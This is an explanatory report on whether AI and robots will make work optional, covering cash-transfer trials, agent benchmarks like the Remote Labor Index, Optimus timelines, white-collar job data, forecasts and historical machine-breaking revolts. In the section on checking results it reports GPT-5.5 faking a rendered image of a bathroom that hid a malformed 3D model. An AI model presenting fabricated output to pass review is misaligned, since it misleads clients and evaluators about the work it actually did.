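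A deeper difficulty is that a lottery winner gets the money while the people around her don't. Her friends still work, her employer can replace her, and wages stay the same. If everyone received the money at once, people who stopped working would have more company, which might lead others to stop too. Employers would also have to raise pay to keep their staff, which would draw some people back to work.

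### Work for its own sake

A common objection to Musk's forecast is that people would be unhappy without work, however much money they received. Musk partly agrees, since he expects the loss of meaningful work to cause unrest.

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested the objection in refugee camps in Bangladesh, where Rohingya refugees have few chances to work legally. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), they divided 745 people into three groups: one got paid work, one got the same amount of money without working, and one got neither. Work improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than cash alone. When the researchers offered the workers a chance to carry on for a while without pay, 66% were willing, even though they were very poor. But a refugee camp offers little else to do, and work may be worth less to people who have more money and other ways to spend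 their time.

Marienthal, a factory settlement in Austria, provides evidence from a rich country. When its textile mill closed around 1930, almost every family lost its wages. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues went to live there and found that people borrowed fewer library books than before, despite having unlimited free time. Jahoda later argued that besides providing pay, a job structures the day, brings people into contact, gives them a shared purpose and a status, and keeps them active.

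Ninety years later, the same municipality offered a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who evaluated the scheme, report in *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, that nearly everyone offered a job took it. Participants gained on all five of Jahoda's counts. The net cost to the public was about €220 per participant a month, while each participant's income rose by €153. Kasy also worked on the German cash trial. He and Lehner think the two policies complement each other, with cash providing security and jobs providing company and routine for people who lack them.

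The Austrian scheme is a partial answer to the objection to Musk. Its jobs existed because a government paid for them, and people still benefited from doing them. A government could keep organising such work after machines became cheaper than workers, although people might get less from it if they knew a robot could finish the task in a minute.

Other people's expectations also seem to cause much of the misery of unemployment. *Changing identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, showed that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one anymore. The economist Andrew Clark had earlier found, in British data, that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also out of work. Status and purpose can evidently come from something other than a wage, at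 least for people old enough to look back on a career, but nobody knows whether this would be true for a 20-year-old who will never have one.

Lottery winners who cut their hours do not seem to regret it, either. The studies Bohmann and colleagues review mostly found that winners' life satisfaction rose or stayed the same, though the results for mental health are mixed. But most winners kept working, and so did most of the German recipients, whose jobs probably contributed to their improvement. These studies are therefore good evidence that people enjoy having more money and a little less work, but much weaker evidence about how people would feel with money and no work.

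If expectations matter this much, the worst time to be without a job would be during the transition to full automation, when some people had lost their jobs but most had not. Afterward, everyone would be in the same position.

### When the neighbours are paid too

The charity GiveDirectly is running a trial in rural Kenya that can show what happens when a whole community has more to spend, which trials that pay scattered individuals cannot. Every adult in 44 villages receives about $0.75 a day for 12 years. People in another 80 villages got the same amount for two years, 71 villages got a lump sum, and 100 villages got nothing. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported the early results in *Universal Basic Income* (2023). Recipients did not work less overall, but many moved from working for others to working for themselves. The villages with 12-year payments or lump sums gained more small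 businesses.

The Kenyan result is typical of poorer countries. A review of 72 cash programmes found that recipients worked more on average (abstract in Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash transfers*). A farmer who could never afford a second cow can buy one and then has more worthwhile work to do. But an American accountant replaced by software could not make their skills valuable again with a purchase of that size.

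In a separate study in Kenya, *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Dennis Egger and colleagues followed what happened when GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households in 653 villages. At its peak the money was worth about 15% of the local economy, yet prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Shops and workshops had spare capacity, so they could sell more without charging more. This gives some support to Musk's claim that payments need not cause inflation, as long as the economy has idle capacity. But villages can also bring in goods from the next town, and a whole country that paid out more than half its GDP while people cut their hours would have much less slack.

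Alaska has the only permanent, nearly universal cash payment in a rich country. The state pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend ($1,606 in 2019) from its oil fund. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work, according to a summary by Bernhard and colleagues.

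Jones and Marinescu suggest that some Alaskans worked less, but that residents spent their dividends locally, which created jobs for others. Under full automation, that spending would not create jobs, because a restaurant with more customers would buy another robot instead of hiring someone. The dividend is also only 2.5% of the $64,000 payment.

The people in these studies also lived in economies where their labour was still in demand, and for most of them the money added to their earnings. A median worker who lost a $64,000 job to a machine and received $12,000 a year would have 81% less income. Even a cheque for the full $64,000 would only replace the lost income, so there is no reason to expect the happiness that the German recipients reported.

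The trials are even less informative about politics. Sarah Miller, a co-author of the OpenResearch papers, summarises their findings on attitudes in *New Research*. Recipients' political outlook changed little, and some came to see work as more important. But their money was a gift from non-profit organisations, and they knew from the start that it would end after three years. Under Musk's plan it would come from the federal government, and people with no wage would depend on it for everything they bought. The trials cannot show how those people would vote, or what they would do if Congress cut the payment.

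## What machines could do, and what had happened to jobs, by late 2026

The cash trials could not show whether machines will end the need for human work, which is the premise of Musk's forecast. By December 2026, the evidence for this premise was much stronger for office work than for physical work. Employment had changed more slowly than the machines, and economists disagreed about how much of the change AI had caused.

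### Work at a computer

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, opening files and running software as a person would. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelance work. The projects included 3D models, floor plans, advertisements, games and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects were very large.

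An agent receives the same instructions and files as the professional did, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if most of them decide that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects the agent passes, with no credit for a project that is 90% finished.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Many agents handed in corrupted or incomplete files, and some made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, published later results in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic published others in *Claude Fable 5.2*, its page for a model released in November 2026.

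| AI system | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

In 13 months, the best result rose from the equivalent of 6 projects out of 240 to 99, because of both better models and more support for the agent. For the Fable 5 test, the Center for AI Safety gave the agent more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. Employers can use the same tools, so the increase is real, but it overstates how much the models themselves improved.

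Even so, progress was remarkably fast. The best agent's odds of passing a project rose from about 1:39 in October 2025 to about 7:10 in November 2026, a 27-fold improvement. If that pace continued, the automation rate would reach 95% by the end of 2027. The remaining projects may be harder, and the trend could stop, but most of this work would stay out of reach for a decade only if progress slowed sharply.

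The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, so a project's length offers little protection from automation. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours.

Full automation also requires the machine to cost no more than a person. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time and passed 15.8% of the projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the professionals' average charge of $633. At Fable 5.2's pass rate, the same budget gives about $360 per acceptable result, which is below that average but above the professionals' median of $200. These are upper estimates, because most projects finished below the limit.

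Somebody also has to check which results are acceptable. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed the malformed model.

### Projects and whole jobs

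A freelance project comes with complete instructions, while an office worker often has to work out what the problem is. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. They warn that an AI could pass every project and still do worse than people at that kind of work.

The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, which is closer to a whole job. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements. Epoch then tested their successors, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard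 Epoch expects of an employee.

AI that meets two-thirds of the requirements can save an employee a lot of time without replacing them. But it may not fall short for long. In an earlier test, AI failed every task that the Epoch researcher Anson Ho took from his own job, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a similar view of Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick 2026), he defines artificial general intelligence as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls the model "almost" there. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs (since using a computer is usually only one part of a job), all of which Musk's "everything" has to include.

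### Robots

By November 2026, improvements in software were weakening one reason to share Burry's doubts about humanoid robots. Google DeepMind announced that month that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept on a narrow task. At that success rate, a robot handling one part a minute would fail more than twice an hour, and somebody would have to deal with each failure.

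General-purpose language models could also control robots, though nobody had designed them specifically to move a body. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave them ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. On RoboDojo Sim, another simulated test, Anthropic reports scores of 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 64.9% for its successor, Fable 5.2. But simulations don't physically wear out parts such as a robot's fingers, and the robot's body has become a larger part of the problem.

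Tesla's Optimus is the obvious test of Musk's own expectations. In October 2026 Musk gave three obstacles to delivering it to customers: its hands, its durability and its AI. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, adds that the robot makers XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same obstacles. Musk's earlier targets were more ambitious:

| When Musk spoke | What he expected |
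|---|---|
| July 2024 | Useful robots in Tesla's factories in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025 |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to customers in late 2027 |
| December 2026 | A useful robot, built at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 |

Tesla missed its 2025 target for Optimus, which was still in research and development in January 2026. Tesla reported on 21 October 2026 that production had begun on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. It called this an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

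The December target comes from Tesla's annual meeting on the 3rd (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). Musk again gave no number of robots (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026). High production for customers is now expected about a year later than Musk forecast in July 2024. The delay is serious but not endless, because the target date is closer now than it was then. If the date keeps slipping at the same rate, production at scale will start in 2028.

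Tesla wants the Fremont line to be able to make 1 million robots a year, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). If it made that many every year from the start of 2028, there would be 8 million robots by the end of 2035. If each robot could do everything a person can and worked 120 hours a week, as much as three full-time workers, they would do the work of 24 million people, compared with the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States alone.

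Robot production would have to grow much faster to make work optional by 2036. If it started at 1 million robots in 2028 and doubled every year, there would be 255 million by the end of 2035, enough to do the work of 765 million people. Factories would have to make 128 million of them in 2035 alone, more than the world's current annual output of cars and trucks. Robots that help build other robots could make such growth easier, but they would need to work well first.

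Software spreads faster than robots because a company can start a thousand more agents as soon as it has the computing power. Office workers could therefore face serious competition from machines years before plumbers do.

### The missing office jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026 with RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. They estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that this estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with 33.4 million on the trend line, a shortfall of 4.5%.

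White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. The other 800,000 are jobs that were never added, and counting them assumes that growth would otherwise have continued as it did before the pandemic. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so total employment rose.

The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. This is what one would expect if AI were doing beginners' work, but the decline is far too small to amount to the end of entry-level jobs.

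The study cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this. In April 2023 ChatGPT had been public for only five months, and the Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates from almost zero to nearly 5%. Even in October 2025, by which time much of the gap must have opened, the best agent could complete only one freelance project in 40. AI can reduce hiring before it can finish whole projects, because an experienced worker who uses it may no longer need an assistant. Still, AI is unlikely to have caused most of the early decline.

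RAISE US also has a reason to take AI job losses seriously. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that it started with more than $500 million for education, training and related programmes. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. That interest is a reason to read the study's estimate carefully, but not to dismiss it, because the study openly discusses other causes.

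ABC17 News published an analysis of more than 120,000 employees at large public technology companies, in which the share aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0% in January 2023 to 6.8% in July 2025. A general hiring freeze could explain most of this drop, even if companies had not singled out young workers. About half of that group would have turned 26 during those two and a half years, which would have lowered the share to about 7.5%. The figures are good evidence that companies hired very few young people, but weak evidence of the reason.

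Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, describes data showing that some new graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession. People without degrees have done comparatively well. According to Guastella (2026), in *What’s the truth about the blue-collar job ‘boom’?*, a Burning Glass analysis found that the gap between their unemployment rate and graduates' has shrunk. This pattern fits the difference between software and robots, but interest rates could also help explain it, because they could hurt technology companies more than building sites or hospitals.

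### Why payroll studies disagree

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, tried to separate AI from such causes in their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to compare occupations that AI affects a lot with those it hardly affects. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most affected occupations fell by 13% relative to the least affected, a figure they revised to 16% in November 2025. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline.

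They also compared workers within the same company, so a company cutting all its hiring because of interest rates would not by itself produce this result. It is harder to rule out that companies had hired too many young programmers in particular during the pandemic.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of both. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Two years after ChatGPT arrived, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average change in pay or hours of more than about 2%.

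These results can both be right. If people aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation and their employment falls by 16%, total employment in the occupation falls by only 1.6%, which a study of the average worker could easily miss. A survey of people at work also leaves out those whom no company hired, though Humlum and Vestergaard studied whole workplaces as well as individuals. Their data also end earlier than the American data, before agents could do much on their own.

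Both results are evidence about an earlier stage, when AI helped people with tasks but rarely finished a project. We can infer little from them about agents like Fable 5.2, which had been available for less than a month by December 2026.

### From ability to use

Most companies had not yet reorganised their work around even the older systems. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. In a Gallup survey in the third quarter, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 37% of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

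Anthropic's experience suggests what happens when a company uses agents as much as it can. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, and junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring.

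The company still needed people, partly because somebody had to check the agents' work. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, like the last human task in the table-making example, so managers hired more for judgement and independence and less for technical knowledge. But a fast-growing AI company is unusual, and a company with flat sales might use the same gains to cut staff.

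Freelance work should be among the first to show losses, because a client can stop buying it without dismissing anybody. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. This is good for freelancers who can do those projects, but we can learn less from it about those whose clients now use a chatbot instead, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post a project.

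The national figures also show no sudden change. Total employment has grown by about 3.7 million since April 2023, or roughly 0.7% a year. Output grew at an average annual rate of about 3.2% in the second and third quarters of 2026. If employment kept growing at its earlier pace, output per job rose by about 2.5% a year. That is somewhat above the long-run American average of about 2%, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend. It is also far below the growth of about 10% a year that would make a universal high income affordable by 2036.

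### What forecasters expect

Predictions of full automation depend heavily on the wording of the question. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts led a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

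An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view. The forecasts gave a 10% chance of automating every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, about when Musk expects money to stop mattering. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. The survey is now useful mainly as history because researchers answered it two years before agents could complete 3% of the Remote Labor Index. The 50% date for tasks had already become 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

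In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The decline in entry-level job advertisements is in the direction he predicted but far smaller, though the period he gave runs until 2030.

McKinsey expects a much slower change. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but only one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs.

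McKinsey's range reflects different speeds of adoption. It would be too low if agents soon became able to do the new jobs as well, a possibility that Mazeika and colleagues raise. A calculator could replace people who did arithmetic, but it could not do the jobs they moved to, whereas an AI with general skills might.

### How fast the change would have to be

The forecasts are easier to compare as numbers of American jobs or workers affected each year:

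| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in white-collar jobs since April 2023 | 0.2 million |
| McKinsey's central estimate of workers who must change occupation | 1.1 million |
| McKinsey's highest estimate | 1.6 million |
| Amodei's upper figure, 20% unemployment within five years | 5 million |
| All work becomes optional by 2045 | 8 million |
| All work becomes optional by 2036 | 16 million |

The last two rows spread 160 million jobs evenly over the years from 2027. They show how far the economy would have to move from its present course for Musk's dates to be right. They are not predictions of unemployment, because people could keep jobs they no longer needed. American employers already lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in a normal year, but most of those people can look for similar work elsewhere, which is harder for a million people whose occupation is disappearing.

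Job losses may also arrive unevenly. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the fall in routine American jobs since the 1980s happened around recessions, when companies were cutting costs anyway. Companies that have learned to use agents but kept their staff could likewise cut jobs in the next downturn. Several years of slow change would then be a poor guide to how fast the transition will happen, and the stock market crash that Burry hopes for could bring forward the job losses he doubted in January.

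Future data would affect the two forecasts differently:

| If the data show | Musk's forecast | Burry's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pass nearly all office tests, and robots do varied work reliably | Stronger on what machines can do | "False" looks wrong if he meant the machines |
| Optimus slips to 2029 or later, and rival robots do too | Weaker on dates, especially for physical work | His doubts about robots look better |
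| Office employment falls by several million within two years | Stronger on replacing workers, but the cheques become urgent | The transition he may have had in mind becomes more likely |
| Hiring recovers when interest rates fall, despite better agents | Weaker, because people still need and find jobs | Weaker, if job losses were to cause the revolution |

The 1.5 million missing jobs do not meet Burry's January test of agents displacing millions of jobs at the biggest companies, because the estimate covers the whole economy and includes jobs lost to other causes. But the share of the freelance projects that agents could complete rose from less than one in twenty when he set the test to two in five by November.

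## Whether job-destroying machines bring revolt: models and history

Burry's revolution would most obviously come about if machines took people's jobs, the owners kept the gains, and the losers overthrew the government. Economists have modelled when people would gain more than they lose by revolting, and English farm labourers in 1830 are an unusually well-documented case of people who lost their wages to machines. Governments that feared revolt have often prevented it with concessions or hangings.

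### When revolt pays

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, argue that the rich men who ran European governments in the nineteenth century gave poorer men the vote because they feared a revolution.

In the model a rich elite governs and a poor majority can rebel. Rebellion always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy. In simplified form, the poor rebel if

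μ × Y / N > w,

where Y is the country's total income, μ is the fraction of the economy that survives the revolution, N is the number of poor people and w is the income each of them has without a revolution.

Suppose a country has 90 workers who earn $20,000 each and 10 owners who earn $220,000 each, for a total income of $4 million. A revolution there would destroy 40% of the economy and leave the owners with nothing. The government can tax income at up to 50%, because people would hide their income at any higher rate, and it shares the money equally among everyone.

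| | Each worker's yearly income | Each owner's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Revolution | $26,700 | $0 |
| 50% tax every year | $30,000 | $130,000 |
| 50% tax in one year out of ten | $21,000 on average | $211,000 on average |

The workers would gain from a revolution, but a permanent tax would be better for both sides. Such a tax is hard to guarantee because the owners can stop paying once the threat of revolt has passed. Workers can usually threaten revolt only when a crisis, such as a lost war or a bad harvest, brings them together. If they expect another chance only one year in ten, the promise of payments is worth about $21,000 a year to them, so they rebel. Payments alone would satisfy them only if they could threaten revolt in about two years out of three.

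When the threat is rarer than that, the owners have to offer something they can't easily take back. In the model this is the vote, which lets workers set the tax themselves every year.

A threat of revolution can therefore produce redistribution without a revolution, an outcome neither Musk nor Burry mentioned. Musk expects the government to send cheques because machines will make them affordable, whereas in this model it sends them because it fears the people who would otherwise go without.

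Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because workers who can frequently threaten revolt can also count on frequent payments. This may explain why Germany's rulers, facing Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state in the 1880s without giving up control, while Britain and France extended the vote. South Korea and Taiwan also redistributed wealth long before they became democracies. Around 1950, when communism seriously threatened both, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Those reforms resemble proposals to give people shares in AI companies, because the new owners received an asset and didn't have to rely on a yearly payment.

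Revolution still happens in the model if workers would get less by voting than by revolting. With a maximum tax of 20%, each worker in the example would get only $24,000, less than they would get from a revolution. A government that could not tax AI owners effectively, perhaps because they recorded their profits abroad, might therefore fail to prevent a revolt even if it wanted to share the gains.

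The elite can also use repression, which Acemoglu and Robinson added to the model in a 2006 book, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' (2024) background paper for the prize. In the example, permanent redistribution costs each owner $90,000 a year, so the owners would prefer to pay for soldiers if soldiers could reliably keep order for less.

### How well the model fits

The evidence for this theory is fairly good, though it is more about how countries become democracies than how they respond to machines. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman's study of about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. More than half involved the kind of conflict over income and wealth that the model describes.

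Daniel Treisman examined 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800 and found that popular mobilisation came before at least three-quarters of them. But he judged that only a third were deliberate choices by rulers, as the model requires. In most of the others, rulers lost control through a mistake. The Academy objects that he defined mistakes very broadly, including decisions that only looked unwise later. Even so, rulers who misjudge a threat may concede too late, and a government that underestimated anger over job losses could face the revolution that the model's well-informed elite would avoid.

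Unlike workers at the start of the model, American workers can already vote. In the simplest version, a majority who lost their wages would vote for high taxes on the owners without needing to threaten anyone. Acemoglu and Robinson later explained that this might not happen because a wealthy minority that loses formal power has a reason to spend more on informal power, through lobbying, control of jobs or even violence. Their example is the American South after the Civil War, where landowners kept much of the plantation economy after slavery was abolished and drove Black voters out of politics. The vote would therefore considerably help people who lose their jobs to AI, but it wouldn't guarantee them an income.

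### The Luddites and Captain Swing

The Luddites were English textile workers who, between 1811 and 1816, smashed machines that threatened their pay or trade. In 1812 Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected districts. The authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot", since many machine-breakers wanted better terms from their employers and had no plan to overthrow the state. The Luddites did not get a lasting ban on the machines.

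A larger wave of unrest followed in the countryside in 1830. Farm labourers had traditionally earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating the grain out of the harvested crop. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, attacked local officials and destroyed machines, often after sending letters signed by the mythical "Captain Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, which makes the Swing riots the largest wave of unrest in English history.

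Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. That comparison alone could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble.

The researchers used differences in soil to separate cause from effect. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay, so those on lighter soil bought more machines. Parishes with lighter soil had not been more violent before 1830 and did not grow more cereals overall, but they had more riots once machines had spread. This is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots.

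The size of the effect is much less certain. Caprettini and Voth estimate that each recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so machines alone would have caused about 0.4 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that took place. Missing records probably explain the discrepancy. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement that mentioned one. Each recorded machine must stand for several that nobody advertised, so the effect of a single machine was probably far smaller.

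The riots offer some support for Burry's warning because the job losses behind them were modest. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, a much smaller difference than the rise to between 10% and 20% that Amodei has warned about. But other hardships also contributed to the riots. Harvests had been poor, and landowners had fenced off common land where labourers used to keep animals. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match but the forest has to be dry.

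People who could find other work were also less likely to riot. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The skilled trades may offer office workers a similar alternative today, as long as robots remain clumsy. If machines learned both kinds of work at about the same time, office workers would not have that alternative.

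### Who gained from the riots

Soldiers suppressed the Swing riots, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death, though the government spared most of them. Two years later, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which gave more men the vote and moved seats from nearly empty villages to the new industrial cities. The prime minister, Earl Grey, had told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

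Scholars disagree about whether the riots helped to pass the Act. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Most of the violence happened between the 1830 and 1831 elections, so they could compare the results before and after. Each nearby riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs, who supported reform, by about 0.47 percentage points. The riots were unrelated to the Whigs' results in 1830, which suggests that places with riots had not already favoured reform more than other places.

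The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points for the Whigs. Their share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%, so the riots would account for about a third of the increase. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of it to the riots. They also report estimates two to five times as large, which use each constituency's distance from where the riots began to isolate their effect. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that those larger estimates are an artefact of the method, and that the evidence doesn't support the claim that fear of revolution won votes for the Whigs.

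A later paper by the same two economists, Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, also weakens the case. It compares the members of the House of Commons who voted for the reform bill in March 1831, before the election, with those who voted against it. The bill passed by 302 votes to 301. The paper finds that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members more than violence did, and that riots in towns had some effect but riots in the countryside had none. This may be compatible with the election result, because most members did not live in the places they represented, while the voters could see the haystacks burning. With a majority of one, though, even a small influence could have decided the vote.

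The rioters got very little. The 1832 Reform Act increased the electorate from about 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but the new voters were mostly men of some property. Grey's government hoped to win over the middle class to keep it from joining forces with the poor. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, more than 50 years after the riots.

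Redistribution on a national scale also took decades. According to figures that Acemoglu and Robinson cite, the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from only 8% of national income in 1867 to 19% in 1927. If elites were redistributing income to prevent a revolution, they did it so slowly that many of the people they had feared died before they could benefit.

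### Forty years without a pay rise

The economic historian Robert Allen called the period when British workers gained little from industrialisation "Engels' pause". He named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s and later wrote *The Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx. In a 2009 paper, Allen found that output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to grow in line with productivity only after the middle of the century.

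Allen argues that new technology greatly increased the demand for capital, which was scarce because the country saved too little. The owners of capital therefore received most of the gains until investment caught up. The workers' later recovery depended on their being needed to run the new machines, so it might not happen again under full automation.

The pause is a serious objection to the idea that people will revolt if machines make a country richer and leave them behind. Britain went through two generations of it without a revolution, though it did have the Luddites, the Swing riots and the Chartists, a mass movement that petitioned Parliament for the vote. However, wages stagnated rather than collapsed, and most people still had work. People might react more strongly to losing all their income within a few years than to forty years of stagnant wages.

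### Riots, protest votes and revolutions

More recent evidence confirms that economic losses cause unrest, but most of that unrest falls well short of revolution. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Austerity and Anarchy* compares government budgets with the number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in Europe from 1919 to 2008. A typical country had about 1.5 such events in a year when public spending rose, and about twice as many when the government cut spending by 5% of GDP or more. Tax rises had much less effect.

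This result matters for Musk's plan even if the payments begin. A universal high income of $64,000 per adult would cost 54% of today's GDP, so cutting it by a tenth would reduce spending by more than 5% of GDP. Unlike most Europeans in the study, recipients might have no wage to fall back on. Once people depended on the payments, a government would find it dangerous to reduce them. That gives recipients some protection as long as the government has reason to fear unrest.

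People whose jobs are threatened by industrial robots usually seem to respond politically by voting differently. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries. They estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that someone of the same age, sex and education would probably have held before robots spread, and from how fast the country then adopted robots. This avoids relying on people's present jobs, which robots may already have changed. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties and were less satisfied with democracy.

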